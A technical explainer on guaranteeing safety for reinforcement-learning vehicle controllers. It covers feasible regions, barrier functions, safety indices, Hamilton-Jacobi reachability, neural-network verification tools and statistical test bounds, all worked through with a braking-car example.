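where xᵢ|ₜ is the state i steps into a prediction that starts at time t. MPC solves this problem on the vehicle at every step, while reinforcement learning solves it before deployment. The task fixes h, but designers can choose g and n. They must respect one condition, which is that g(x₀|ₜ) ≤ 0 has to imply h(xₜ) ≤ 0, so that a state can't pass the substitute constraint while violating the real one.

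The simplest choice is to set g = h for n steps, which Yang and colleagues call a pointwise constraint. Integrated Decision and Control uses this constraint with n = 25.

### Initial and endless feasibility

A state is initially feasible if some policy satisfies the substitute constraint from it. For example, when n = 1, a state with a speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 5 metres is initially feasible, because the gap is still 3 metres after one step. A policy is initially feasible in a state if it satisfies the substitute constraint from that state.

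A policy is endlessly feasible in a state if it is initially feasible there and in every later state it leads to. The set of all such states is the policy's endlessly feasible region, or its feasible region for short. A policy that never brakes has a very small feasible region, containing only the states in which the car is standing still.

Yang and colleagues also define endless feasibility for a state without fixing a policy. This definition is stricter than readers who know MPC may expect, because *every* choice that satisfies the substitute constraint, at every step, must lead to another initially feasible state. One good choice is not enough, since the car selects among the permitted actions by their reward, and in the braking example the gentlest one has the highest reward.

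The maximum feasible region contains every state from which at least one policy keeps h ≤ 0 forever, so no policy can be safe outside it. In the stepped model, a car travelling at 20 m/s is in this region if its gap is at least 21 metres.

A short horizon makes the substitute constraint easy to satisfy but makes the car less safe. The numbers below come from working through the braking model by hand, one time step at a time, for an MPC controller that brakes as little as its constraint allows.

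| Steps checked (n) | Smallest gap that passes at 20 m/s | Safe from every state that passes, up to | Crashes from any distance, from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 m | 1 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 5 | 9.0 m | 4 m/s | 9 m/s |
| 10 | 15.5 m | 9 m/s | 19 m/s |
| 20 | 21.0 m | 19 m/s | 39 m/s |

With n = 10, the controller of a car at 19 m/s does not brake while the gap is 19 metres or more, because ten steps of coasting are then free of collisions. Stopping from 19 m/s also takes 19 metres, so the gap is already too short when the controller starts to brake, and the car crashes however far away it started. A car at 9 m/s or less can stop within nine steps, so a plan that satisfies the constraint always leaves enough room to stop.

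Yang and colleagues observe the same pattern in their MPC experiments. With short horizons, some cars crash even though they start inside the maximum feasible region. As the horizon n grows, the controller's feasible region expands and the initially feasible region shrinks. At n = 10, both almost coincide with the maximum feasible region. According to the table, they can only coincide at moderate speeds.

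They also prove in general that if one substitute constraint is weaker than another, and both are weaker than the real one, the weaker constraint has the larger initially feasible region and the smaller endlessly feasible region. Making a constraint stronger than the real one doesn't solve the problem either, because it can exclude states that the car could have handled.

### Why a policy is safe inside its region

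The central theorem for applying a policy is short. If xₜ lies in the endlessly feasible region of π, for any permitted choice of g, and the car always applies uₜ = π(xₜ), then h(xₜ₊ᵢ) ≤ 0 for every i from 0 to infinity. The proof has four steps:

1. By the definition of the region, π satisfies the substitute constraint from xₜ and from every later state that f and π generate.
2. Satisfying it from a state includes g ≤ 0 at the first predicted point, which is the state itself. Designers may only use a g for which this implies h ≤ 0.
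3. So h ≤ 0 in every state that f and π generate.
4. The states that the car passes through are the ones that f and π generate.

Yang and colleagues do not write out the last step, because the same f appears in both of their problems, but it is still an assumption about the world. If the real car does not follow f, step 3 still holds, but only for a sequence of states that the car never visits.

The time step alone can cause this. Suppose an engineer computes the region from d ≥ v²/20 and runs the policy in the stepped model. A car at 20 m/s with a gap of exactly 20 metres is inside the region, but it brakes fully from the first step and still hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. A slippery road changes f far more than the time step does.

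The theorem also assumes that the car knows its state exactly and that its motion has no random component. Even then, most of the difficulty is in finding the region, because the definition already requires the policy to stay feasible forever. In the two-dimensional braking task, Yang and colleagues find the region by brute force, running one episode from each starting state. Larger problems need a function that shows whether a state is inside the region.

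### Control barrier functions

Such a function is a safety certificate (Yang and colleagues call it a "feasibility function"), and the region is where its value is zero or below. One way to build a certificate is to look for a control invariant set, which is a set of states that the car never has to leave because from each one, some available action keeps the car in the set.

A control barrier function B describes a control invariant set through two conditions:

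- B(x) > 0 wherever h(x) > 0, so the set contains no violations.
- In every state x, some available action leads to a next state x′ with B(x′) ≤ B(x) − α(B(x)).

The function α is increasing, and its output never exceeds its input in magnitude. Yang and colleagues use α(z) = 0.1z, which turns the second condition into B(x′) ≤ 0.9B(x). If B is −10, the next value can be at most −9. The car can thus use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin per step, and B never becomes positive.

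One candidate function for the braking car is B = −d + kv², where k determines how much distance the car must keep. With k = 0.05, the region is the familiar d ≥ v²/20, or 20 metres at 20 m/s. With k = 0.5, the car needs 200 metres at the same speed. A function this cautious is safe, but it excludes most of the states in which the policy could have driven normally.

Even with k = 0.05, the limit on the rate of change makes the car brake early. Coasting at 20 m/s uses up 2 metres of the margin in one step, and the limit allows at most a tenth of the margin per step. The car can therefore coast only if the margin is at least 20 metres and the gap at least 40 metres, although it could stop within 21 metres. In the experiments, cars under this constraint also slow down well before they reach the edge of the region.

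The second condition is hard to check because the brakes have a limit. In the stepped model, B = −d + 0.05v² rises by 0.05 per step even under full braking. If B lies between −0.5 and 0, full braking therefore cannot satisfy B(x′) ≤ 0.9B(x), so the function is not strictly a valid control barrier function for this model. Adding v/20 to the function fixes this for whole-number speeds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose α by trial and did not verify the condition. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise places the main difficulty in finding a valid function when actions are limited, rather than in using one afterwards.

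### Safety indices

A safety index is a recipe for building a similar function. It adds time derivatives to the constraint function, so that the speed of approach counts as well as the distance:

φ = h + k₁ḣ + k₂ḧ + … + kₙh⁽ⁿ⁾.

The coefficients must make all roots of 1 + k₁s + … + kₙsⁿ negative real numbers, and the action must directly affect the rate at which φ changes. Designers may also replace h by another function with the same safe set, to bend the boundary into a better shape. During operation the condition is

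φ(x′) ≤ max{ φ(x) − η, 0 }.

An index above zero must fall by at least η per step. An index at or below zero must not become positive but, unlike B, it can rise to zero at any speed. The car can therefore wait until it reaches the edge of the region to brake.

For the braking car, h = −d and its derivative is v, so the plainest index is −d + kv. This is the driving-school rule of keeping a fixed time gap. Yang and colleagues use a more flexible form,

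φ = 0.12 − dᵖ + kv,

with an adjustable power p. (They write n, which is the horizon above.) They cite a design rule that ensures the brakes can always keep φ from becoming positive. For p = 1 and speeds up to 20 m/s, the rule requires k to be at least 2, in other words a two-second gap.

With p = 0.5 and k = 0.23, the required gap at 20 m/s is 22.3 metres, close to the true minimum. Stepping through the model by hand confirms that full braking keeps the car within the region the index allows. A badly chosen index can be too strict at low speed and dangerous at high speed. With p = 2 and k = 5, which break the design rule, the index requires a gap of more than 2 metres at 1 m/s, where 10 centimetres is enough. At 20 m/s it allows a gap of 10 metres, from which the car cannot stop.

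### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from the future violations themselves instead of a guessed formula. For a policy π, the certificate is the worst value of h along the whole future path:

F^π(x) = max over t of h(xₜ),  x₀ = x.

If the worst value is at most zero, then all of them are. The function therefore marks exactly the states from which π never violates the constraint. It also satisfies an equation that links each state to the next:

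F^π(x) = max{ h(x), F^π(x′) }.

The best achievable function, F*(x) = max{ h(x), min over u of F*(x′) }, replaces F^π(x′) with the minimum of F*(x′) over the available actions and marks the maximum feasible region. For the braking car, the safest policy always brakes fully, and its function in continuous time is −d + v²/20. This equals the barrier function with k = 0.05, but the constraint built from it is looser because it requires only that the next value be at most zero. The car may therefore coast until the gap is 22 metres instead of 40.

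The method can also account for disturbances such as wind. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) defines the value in that case by assuming the worst possible disturbance within known bounds and the controller's best response to it. A state is safe only if the controller can keep satisfying the constraints under that disturbance, which can make the result very cautious.

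Reinforcement learning can find F by repeatedly applying its equation, just as it finds an ordinary value function. The plain equation does not guarantee that this converges, so researchers add a discount factor:

F(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{ h(x), F(x′) }.

With γ below 1, repeated updates converge to a single solution, but its zero level is no longer exactly the edge of the safe region. The error disappears as γ approaches 1 but is not negligible at the common value of 0.99. In the stepped braking model, the discounted function classifies a gap of 19.5 metres at 20 m/s as safe, yet a car that starts there hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s. This happens because the early, safe values of h pull the average below zero, even though a violation follows two seconds later. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) describes this as the difficulty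 in joining the two fields, because the equation must suit dynamic programming and still keep the meaning of reachability.

### How the certificates enter training

In Integrated Decision and Control, training penalises violations at each of 25 predicted steps. With a certificate, such as a barrier function or safety index, the algorithm needs only the current state and the next one. If engineers have written the certificate by hand, the algorithm adds its inequality to the policy's optimisation problem. Some researchers train a network to represent the barrier function alongside the policy. Others instead keep the certificate on the vehicle as a safeguard for another controller.

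A Hamilton-Jacobi function depends on the policy, so it has to change as the policy improves. Yu and colleagues train it as a second critic. They minimise over the policy, and maximise over a multiplier λ, the quantity

E[ −V(s) + λ(s) F^π(s) ],

where V is the expected reward from state s. Because λ depends on the state, the algorithm can apply heavy pressure where the policy is unsafe and none where it is comfortably safe. A single multiplier for the average cannot do this. In doomed states, however, F^π stays positive whatever the policy does, and λ would grow without limit. Yu and colleagues therefore cap it.

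The same problem undermines the convergence theorem for Integrated Decision and Control, which assumes that every training state permits a safe policy. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the assumption by training differently inside and outside the current feasible region:

- Inside, the new policy maximises the reward, but only among actions that keep the car inside.
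- Outside, it ignores the reward and minimises the certificate F.

The region provably never shrinks under this rule. Let π be the old policy and π′ the new one. Following π′ for one step and π afterwards gives a certificate value no higher than F^π in any state. Each additional step under π′ lowers the value or leaves it unchanged, until π′ makes every decision. Thus F^π′ ≤ F^π everywhere, and any state whose value was at or below zero still has a value at or below zero. The distance between F^π and the best possible F* also shrinks by at least a factor γ per round.

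The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions, with exact updates in each state. A neural network shares its weights between states, so an update that helps in one state can harm another, and the region can still shrink. Yang and colleagues also relax the boundary in their implementation, where the certificate is γᴺ and N is the number of steps until the first violation. They treat a state as feasible if the network's estimate is below 0.1 instead of zero. If γ is 0.99, this accepts any state with at least 230 violation-free steps ahead.

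Feasible policy iteration had no violations in four control tasks with up to six state variables, including following another car and keeping a lane. These tests started from a grid of feasible states and used three random seeds. Constrained policy optimisation, a widely used method for expected-cost constraints, violated the lane-keeping constraint in every episode. In four larger robot-navigation tasks, feasible policy iteration kept violations near zero but did not eliminate them. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) combines Hamilton-Jacobi values with the same division between earning reward and recovering safety.

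In the braking task, the feasible region grows during training. Yang and colleagues train a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, using a ten-step pointwise constraint. At iteration 10 the feasible region is small, and fast cars crash even from states where a good policy could have stopped them. Some states satisfy the constraint for ten steps but lead to a crash later. By iteration 10,000 the region is close to that of the MPC controller. The paper plots these regions but does not report their areas.

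The network also approaches the maximum region with each of the three certificates, but the early stages differ. With the barrier function, the initially and endlessly feasible regions are almost the same throughout training, because the limit on the rate of change stops the car from rushing to the edge. With the safety index and the Hamilton-Jacobi constraint, the half-trained policy passes the one-step check in many states from which it later crashes, so a low one-step violation rate is poor evidence that training has finished.

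### What the certificates cost in high dimensions

The classical way to compute a Hamilton-Jacobi function is to lay a grid over the state variables, with, say, 100 values for each, and store F at every combination. The braking car has two state variables, so its grid needs 10,000 numbers. Six variables need 10¹², or about four terabytes at four bytes each, and the 41 inputs that Integrated Decision and Control uses for a left turn would need 10⁸². Ganai and colleagues report that engineers have applied grid methods to systems with at most six dimensions.

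A formula for a barrier function or safety index takes almost no time to evaluate, even with many variables. Finding one that is valid and not needlessly cautious is harder, and neither method provides a way to obtain the maximum region. Yang and colleagues note that tuning such a function to reach that region usually requires another tool, such as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

Neural networks avoid the grid. The survey by Ganai and colleagues includes learned versions with up to 112 dimensions, though most of these are readings from a simulated laser scanner. The dimension count is the size of the network's input and does not measure how accurately the network found the boundary. DeepReach (2021) trains a network to satisfy the underlying differential equation at sampled states. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports that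 DeepReach needs a lot of data and struggles when the dynamics and constraints are complex.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) makes learning more stable by using the fact that the safest action in many systems is an extreme one, like full braking. The algorithm can therefore compare the certificate's values for extreme actions and train the policy to copy the best one. It learned accurate functions on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions.

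A learned network comes without a proof of safety, because approximation errors can move the boundary outwards, and then F(x) ≤ 0 no longer implies that the car can stay safe. Methods that formally verify the network are again limited by scale. Yang and colleagues see the same trade-off in a second example, a unicycle avoiding a round obstacle. A learned Hamilton-Jacobi function, which came without a guarantee, gave a much larger feasible region than a handwritten barrier function. Some paths that began outside the barrier function's region still avoided the obstacle, which shows that the handwritten function excluded usable states.

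In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to a car swerving around an obstacle on a low-grip surface. Their h combines the distance to the obstacle with a measure of whether the car is about to spin, since a swerve that avoids the obstacle can still end in a skid. They learn the certificate from more than 300 avoidance runs by five professional drivers. Its six inputs are the car's forward and sideways velocity, its rate of turn, and the obstacle's relative position and angle. As the speed rises from 10 to 15 m/s, the unsafe zone grows mainly in front of the obstacle, which is consistent with the braking formula.

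To see whether looking ahead helps, they also trained a policy with the current value of h in place of the certificate. In simulation, the car avoided the obstacle under both policies. It returned to its lane without leaving the road or turning too far in 100 per cent of runs with the certificate and 70 per cent without it. These are averages over ten random seeds, so the difference could come from only three runs. The team also ran the policy on a production car.

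The training procedure does not guarantee that the policy will satisfy the constraints forever. The theory requires safety against the worst disturbance, but the learning target uses only the recorded next state, so it reflects only the disturbances that occurred. The certificate also enters the policy's training as an expected-cost constraint. A state outside the safe set has a cost of up to 1 per step, and the limit on the discounted total is 1, so the policy may spend some time outside. Meeting the constraint would keep the car inside the safe set if the limit were zero and the certificate were exact. At the limit used, the certificate mainly provides an earlier warning during training.

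## How can a trained policy be checked before it drives?

Training with a certificate doesn't prove that the finished network keeps the car safe. Yang and colleagues argue that engineers must identify a policy's feasible region before they deploy it. Offline training helps because the policy they examine is the one that will drive. If a policy keeps learning on the road, the engineers' results apply only to the version they examined.

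Engineers can check a fixed policy by formal verification or statistical testing. Formal verification proves a statement about every state in a set, but only for a mathematical model of the car. Statistical testing runs the policy in a sample of cases, using a real car if necessary, and bounds how often it would fail in other cases drawn the same way.

### Following a set of states

Reachability analysis follows the car from a whole set of starting states at once, whereas a simulation follows it from only one. For example, the set might contain every state in which the car is approaching a stationary obstacle at a speed v between 19 and 20 m/s, with a margin m between 48 and 49 metres. The margin is the gap minus the required 2 metres. A very small policy brakes at v − m/4 m/s² when that number is positive and coasts otherwise. This policy is a single neuron with a ReLU activation, which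 passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero.

1. Bound the network's output. The value of v − m/4 is lowest at 19 − 49/4 = 6.75 and highest at 20 − 48/4 = 8, so the car brakes at between 6.75 and 8 m/s².
2. Carry the set through the dynamics model. In a step of 0.1 seconds the margin shrinks by 0.1v, so it ends up between 46 and 47.1 metres. The speed falls by a tenth of the braking, so it ends up between 19 − 0.8 = 18.2 and 20 − 0.675 = 19.325 m/s.
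3. Check that the margin is at least zero everywhere in the new box.
4. Repeat from the new box.

If every box passes, no starting state in the original set leads to a violation within the steps checked. The boxes contain every state the modelled car can reach, but they can also contain states it cannot reach. A box that overlaps the unsafe region therefore does not prove that the policy is unsafe.

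### Why the bounds loosen

Step 2 overestimated the range of possible speeds because it combined the lowest speed with the hardest braking, although this policy brakes harder when the car is faster. Substituting the policy into the dynamics gives a new speed of v − 0.1(v − m/4) = 0.9v + 0.025m, which lies between 18.3 and 19.225 m/s. The box was about 22 per cent too wide after a single step, and each further step starts from a box that is already too large. After 15 steps, the car's possible speeds differ by at most 0.28 m/s, while the boxes allow a range of 5.7 m/s.

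Early verification tools were prone to this because they computed bounds on the network and passed them to a separate tool for the dynamics. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that the resulting sets were often much too large. Newer tools keep the formula, as in 0.9v + 0.025m, for as long as they can. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for a larger network. The verifier works back from the output to the input, replacing each ReLU with two straight lines, one never above it and one never below it. The result is a linear formula in the starting state, whose lowest and highest values over a box are easy to compute.

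The lines are exact if a neuron's input is always positive or always negative over the set. If the sign can change, there is an error. For inputs between −2 and 2, the upper line rises from 0 to 2, so it gives 1 at an input of zero, where the true output is 0. Splitting the set so that the input is negative in one half and positive in the other removes this error. Verifiers split repeatedly in a procedure called branch and bound, computing bounds for each piece, setting aside the pieces that pass, and splitting the rest. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The verifier also searches for a violation, which would end the check immediately. If time runs out before it finds either a proof or a violation, the result is "unknown".

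The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as the number of grid cells does in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Verifiers avoid most of these pieces by splitting only where the bounds are inconclusive, but they have to split more when the horizon is long or the set is close to the unsafe region. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to reduce the computation by combining the forward analysis with a backward one, which finds the earlier states that lead to a given set.

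The shape of the set also matters. If a square set of positions turns by 45 degrees as the car changes heading, the smallest upright box around it has twice its area. Tools that use more flexible shapes avoid much of this added area but need more computation per step.

### What current tools can verify

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 benchmarks, all with a neural network as the controller. The table gives the time each tool took to prove that the controller meets its specification, and a dash means the tool produced no proof.

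| | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Simple car steering to a target | 4 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | – | 7.1 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | – | – |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | – |
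| Spacecraft docking | 4 | – | – | – | – |

The car-following proof covers a narrow situation. The car in front starts 79 to 100 metres ahead at about 32 m/s and brakes at roughly 2 m/s², and the controlled car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The tools prove that, for the next five seconds, the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the controlled car travels in 1.4 seconds. By then the car in front is still moving at about 23 m/s, so the proof doesn't cover the rest of the stop. To extend the guarantee indefinitely, engineers would have to show that every state reachable after five seconds lies inside a region from which the policy is known to stay safe. Covering normal driving would also take a great many such proofs, or much larger sets of starting conditions. In the steering benchmark, the starting positions fill a square of only 5 by 5 centimetres.

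In the docking benchmark, CORA's simulated runs look stable, but the set of reachable states it computes "explodes" over time. JuliaReach could prove safety only after halving the range of starting speeds. Of the two robot controllers, the robust one learned from whole sets of uncertain states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the other. Designers can thus train a policy to be easier to verify, which is a good reason to plan the check before training starts.

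The competition's controllers have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The left-turn policy in Integrated Decision and Control is within this range in size, with 512 hidden neurons, but it has 41 inputs. None of the benchmarks includes a busy intersection, where the verifier would also need a set of possible movements for every other road user.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) presents a newer tool that applies branch and bound to the network and the dynamics together. The tests used discrete-time versions of the same benchmarks, so the times are not directly comparable with those in the table. The tool proved six of the eight specifications that hold, including car following, which took 0.5 seconds. It failed on the quadrotor and the docking task, as did the five other tools tested. Akinwande and colleagues write that the best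 existing solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomy applications.

### Verifying a learned certificate

A certificate avoids accumulating errors over many steps because its conditions concern only one step. A learned certificate F defines a safe region where F(x) ≤ 0. For every state x in that region, a verifier must prove that x satisfies the constraint and that the next state x′ under the policy also has F(x′) ≤ 0. If both conditions hold, a modelled car that starts in the region never leaves it.

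The verifier covers the state space with small pieces and bounds F and the dynamics over each one. Pieces that lie completely outside the region need no further check. The bounds have to be tight near the region's boundary, and most of the pieces the verifier splits are there.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) verifies neural control barrier functions in continuous time. The condition to be checked depends on the network's slope as well as its value, so the method bounds both. For a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the quickest check took 1.7 seconds and 1,432 pieces, whereas dReal, a general-purpose solver, took 635 seconds. The largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 seconds, and dReal did not finish within the time limit. But on another problem, a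 network with only two layers of 64 neurons needed more than three million pieces and 36 minutes, so network size is evidently not the only thing that determines how much computation a check needs. The benchmarks include systems with two state variables and a cart balancing a pole, which has four.

A valid control barrier function guarantees that a safe action exists, but the trained policy may not choose it. Either the verifier must check the barrier condition for the policy's own action instead of the best available one, or the car needs a safety filter that enforces the condition while it drives. Li and colleagues also show how to verify the policy's own action.

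### A verified robot that still collided

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied reachability analysis to a policy that the team then ran on a real wheeled robot. They used a model-free algorithm to train the policy in simulation to reach a goal in a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. The safety constraint limited the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of runs, with a cost of 1 for each time step within half a metre of an obstacle. This gives rare bad runs more weight than an ordinary expected-cost constraint does. The network had 26 inputs, mostly laser distance readings, and the team limited its hidden layers to 26 neurons each so that verification would be possible.

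One check, run after training, went through the states along recorded runs. For each state, a tool called POLAR computed guaranteed bounds on the policy's speed and steering commands, assuming that every input could be wrong by up to 0.01. The check then took the lowest, middle and highest value of each command within these bounds and simulated the robot's movement for one control interval under all nine combinations. A state counted as safe if none of the nine movements brought the robot within 0.4 metres of an obstacle. The check took about 2.5 seconds per state.

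| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Runs with a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| States assessed as safe | 99.1% | 99.2% |

He et al. acknowledge that only the bounds on the commands are a formal guarantee, and describe the rest as a sampled robustness test. They also take the stable safety rate as a sign that the policy keeps its margins in the real world. This is hard to accept because collisions became almost five times as frequent over 500 real trials while the safety rate rose slightly.

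The pass rate is insensitive to collisions because it counts states instead of runs. In the real runs, 99.9 per cent of states passed when the run succeeded, and 91.0 per cent still passed when it ended in a collision, because the robot spends most of a run away from obstacles. If all runs are equally long and the few that timed out resemble the successful ones, the overall rate is 0.92 × 99.9 + 0.08 × 91.0, or about 99.2 per cent, even though about 8 per cent of runs end in a collision. The check also covers only the next control interval, so a state can pass when a collision is already unavoidable.

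The safety rate is useful for finding states in which small sensor errors matter, but it is not the probability of a safe run. In simulation, a policy trained with no safety constraint had a safety rate of 98.4 per cent and collided in 15.0 per cent of runs, while another with a rate of 97.4 per cent collided in only 4.0 per cent.

### What a failure-free test proves

Statistical testing needs no model of the car and works for a network of any size. Suppose the policy fails in a fraction p of cases, and engineers draw n test cases independently from the same distribution. The probability that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, engineers rule out any p for which such a clean record would have a probability below 5 per cent. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

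p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for large n,

where the 3 comes from −ln 0.05 ≈ 2.996. For the 100 simulated crossings of Integrated Decision and Control, the bound is 3.0 per cent. For the nine crossings with a real car, it is 28 per cent. Showing that a policy fails in fewer than one case in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. One failure raises the bound considerably. With a single collision in 100 runs, the failure rate could be as high as 4.7 per cent.

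The 95 per cent describes the method, not this particular policy. A policy whose true failure rate is above the bound has less than a 5 per cent chance of producing a clean record. This no longer holds if engineers test many policies and keep the best one. Suppose 20 policies each fail in 3 per cent of cases. Each has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 100 runs, but the chance that at least one passes is about 62 per cent. The same problem arises if engineers adjust a policy after a failure and run it on the same cases again. They need fresh test cases for the final version, and any later change restarts the count of runs.

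### Conformal and scenario bounds

A pass-or-fail count doesn't show how close the car came to failing. Conformal prediction uses measured values instead. Suppose engineers run 99 test cases, record the smallest distance to another road user in each, and find that the closest approach overall was 1.4 metres. If the next case comes from the same distribution, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that the car comes closer than 1.4 metres is at most 1 per cent. This bound holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

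However, the 1 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 tests that engineers could have drawn, so it may be too low for the set they did draw. To be 95 per cent confident about that set, they must raise the bound to about 3 per cent, the same bound that 99 tests without a failure would give.

Engineers can also use conformal prediction to add a safety margin. For each of 99 recorded encounters, they measure the largest error in the predicted position of the oncoming car over the whole 2.5-second forecast. The largest error in the next encounter has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the fifth-largest of these 99 errors, so they can add that distance to the required clearance. If the wider clearance makes the car drive differently, other drivers may react differently, and the recorded errors would then no longer come from the same distribution as the new ones.

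The scenario approach deals with choices that engineers make from the test cases themselves. Suppose they run a policy with an adjustable clearance and select the smallest one that avoids a collision in all N sampled cases. If a larger clearance is never less safe, the probability that the chosen clearance fails in more than a fraction ε of new cases is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. This is the same expression as for a failure-free test, and 59 cases are enough for ε = 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. For a convex problem with d adjustable numbers, the bound becomes

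Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ,  i = 0, …, d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of N. With ten adjustable numbers, engineers need about 310 cases for the same guarantee. The policy network in Integrated Decision and Control has roughly 77,000 weights and its training problem isn't convex, so this formula cannot certify the training itself. It suits a few settings that engineers tune afterwards.

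All these bounds hold only if the test cases resemble deployment. Suppose a policy fails in 0.1 per cent of approaches on dry roads and 20 per cent on wet ones. Engineers who run 1,000 tests on dry roads have about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures, in which case they report a bound of 0.3 per cent. If a tenth of the approaches in real use are on wet roads, the true failure rate is 2.1 per cent, seven times the bound. Engineers could avoid this mistake by testing wet and dry roads separately and weighting the two bounds by how often each condition occurs, but only if they know to look for the difference.

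Testers often hand-pick difficult situations because these reveal faults quickly, but the failure rate in such situations does not estimate the failure rate on the road. The 32 staged scenarios in the later Volvo test, for example, cannot be used to bound how often the car would fail in ordinary traffic.

### Declaring the conditions of use

The operational design domain (ODD) is the manufacturer's declaration of the conditions in which an automated system may drive, such as road types, speeds, weather and lighting. A safety case is the argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for that use. The assumptions behind each check belong in both. If a proof assumes that the car can brake at 8 m/s², the ODD has to exclude roads too slippery for that, and the safety case has to explain how the car recognises them. The same applies to assumptions about the range of starting states,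 the largest sensor error and the behaviour of other drivers.

An operational design domain (ODD) usually lists which conditions are allowed but not how common they are. The list is enough for a formal proof that covers every allowed condition, but a statistical bound on the failure rate also depends on how often each condition occurs. A system tested in a dry city can fail much more often in a rainy one, even if the ODD permits rain in both. The safety case should therefore record where the test cases came from and how often each condition occurred in them.

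The 2022 international standard ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when nothing is broken. A typical example is a policy that brakes too late because its training never included wet roads. Faults such as a failed sensor or a computer error fall under ISO 26262 instead. Developers who follow ISO 21448 look for hazardous scenarios, both those they already know about and those they haven't yet thought of, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not make any particular number of clean test runs a general proof of safety.

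UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, sets binding rules for automated lane keeping in the countries that apply it. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow speeds up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes. The regulation restricts the system to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions, so its approval tests do not cover a policy for urban intersections. WP.29, the UN forum that writes these rules, scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. Under the draft, manufacturers would provide a safety case and keep monitoring their systems after release. This monitoring could reveal differences between the test cases and actual use.

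## What is left of a guarantee when the model has a bounded error?

Formal verification and the theory of feasible regions assume that the car moves exactly as the dynamics model predicts, which no real car does. In the mildest case, the model's error at each step never exceeds a known amount. A guarantee can still hold if the policy keeps some extra distance from the constraint. The distance it needs depends on how fast the errors add up.

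### How errors add up

Suppose the real car moves according to zₖ₊₁ = f(zₖ, uₖ) + wₖ, where wₖ is everything the model f leaves out and is never larger than ε. If the model predicts from the car's true state, its prediction is off by at most ε after one step. The second step adds a new error of up to ε and starts from a slightly wrong state, so the old error may also grow.

The Lipschitz constant L limits this growth. It is the largest factor by which one step of the model can increase the distance between two states. The error eⱼ after j steps therefore satisfies eⱼ₊₁ ≤ L eⱼ + ε, and adding up the contributions gives

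eⱼ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lʲ⁻¹) = ε(Lʲ − 1)/(L − 1).

If L is exactly 1, the sum is simply jε.

With ε = 0.02 metres and L = 1.05, the bound is about 0.95 metres after 25 steps and 4.2 metres after 50. Fifty errors of 2 centimetres add up to only 1 metre, so most of the 4.2 metres comes from the growth of earlier errors. Halving ε would halve the bound, but raising L from 1.05 to 1.1 increases the 50-step bound to 23 metres. If L is 1 or more, the bound grows without limit, so no fixed margin is enough for a guarantee with no time limit.

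### Why the bound is loose

For the braking car with steps of 0.1 seconds and a fixed sequence of accelerations, L is about 1.05 if distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second. Suppose the road slopes down by 2 per cent and the model does not include slopes. Gravity then adds about 0.2 m/s² to the car's acceleration, so the error in the predicted speed grows by 0.02 m/s at each step. After 50 steps, the real gap is 2.45 metres smaller than predicted, while the formula's bound is 4.2 metres. After 100 steps, the gap is 9.9 metres smaller than predicted, and the bound is 52 metres.

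The formula overestimates the error because it assumes that every step multiplies the existing error by the largest possible factor, whatever its direction. In the braking car, an error in speed adds to the error in the gap at each step, but an error in the gap carries over unchanged. The actual error therefore grows with the square of the time, while the bound grows exponentially.

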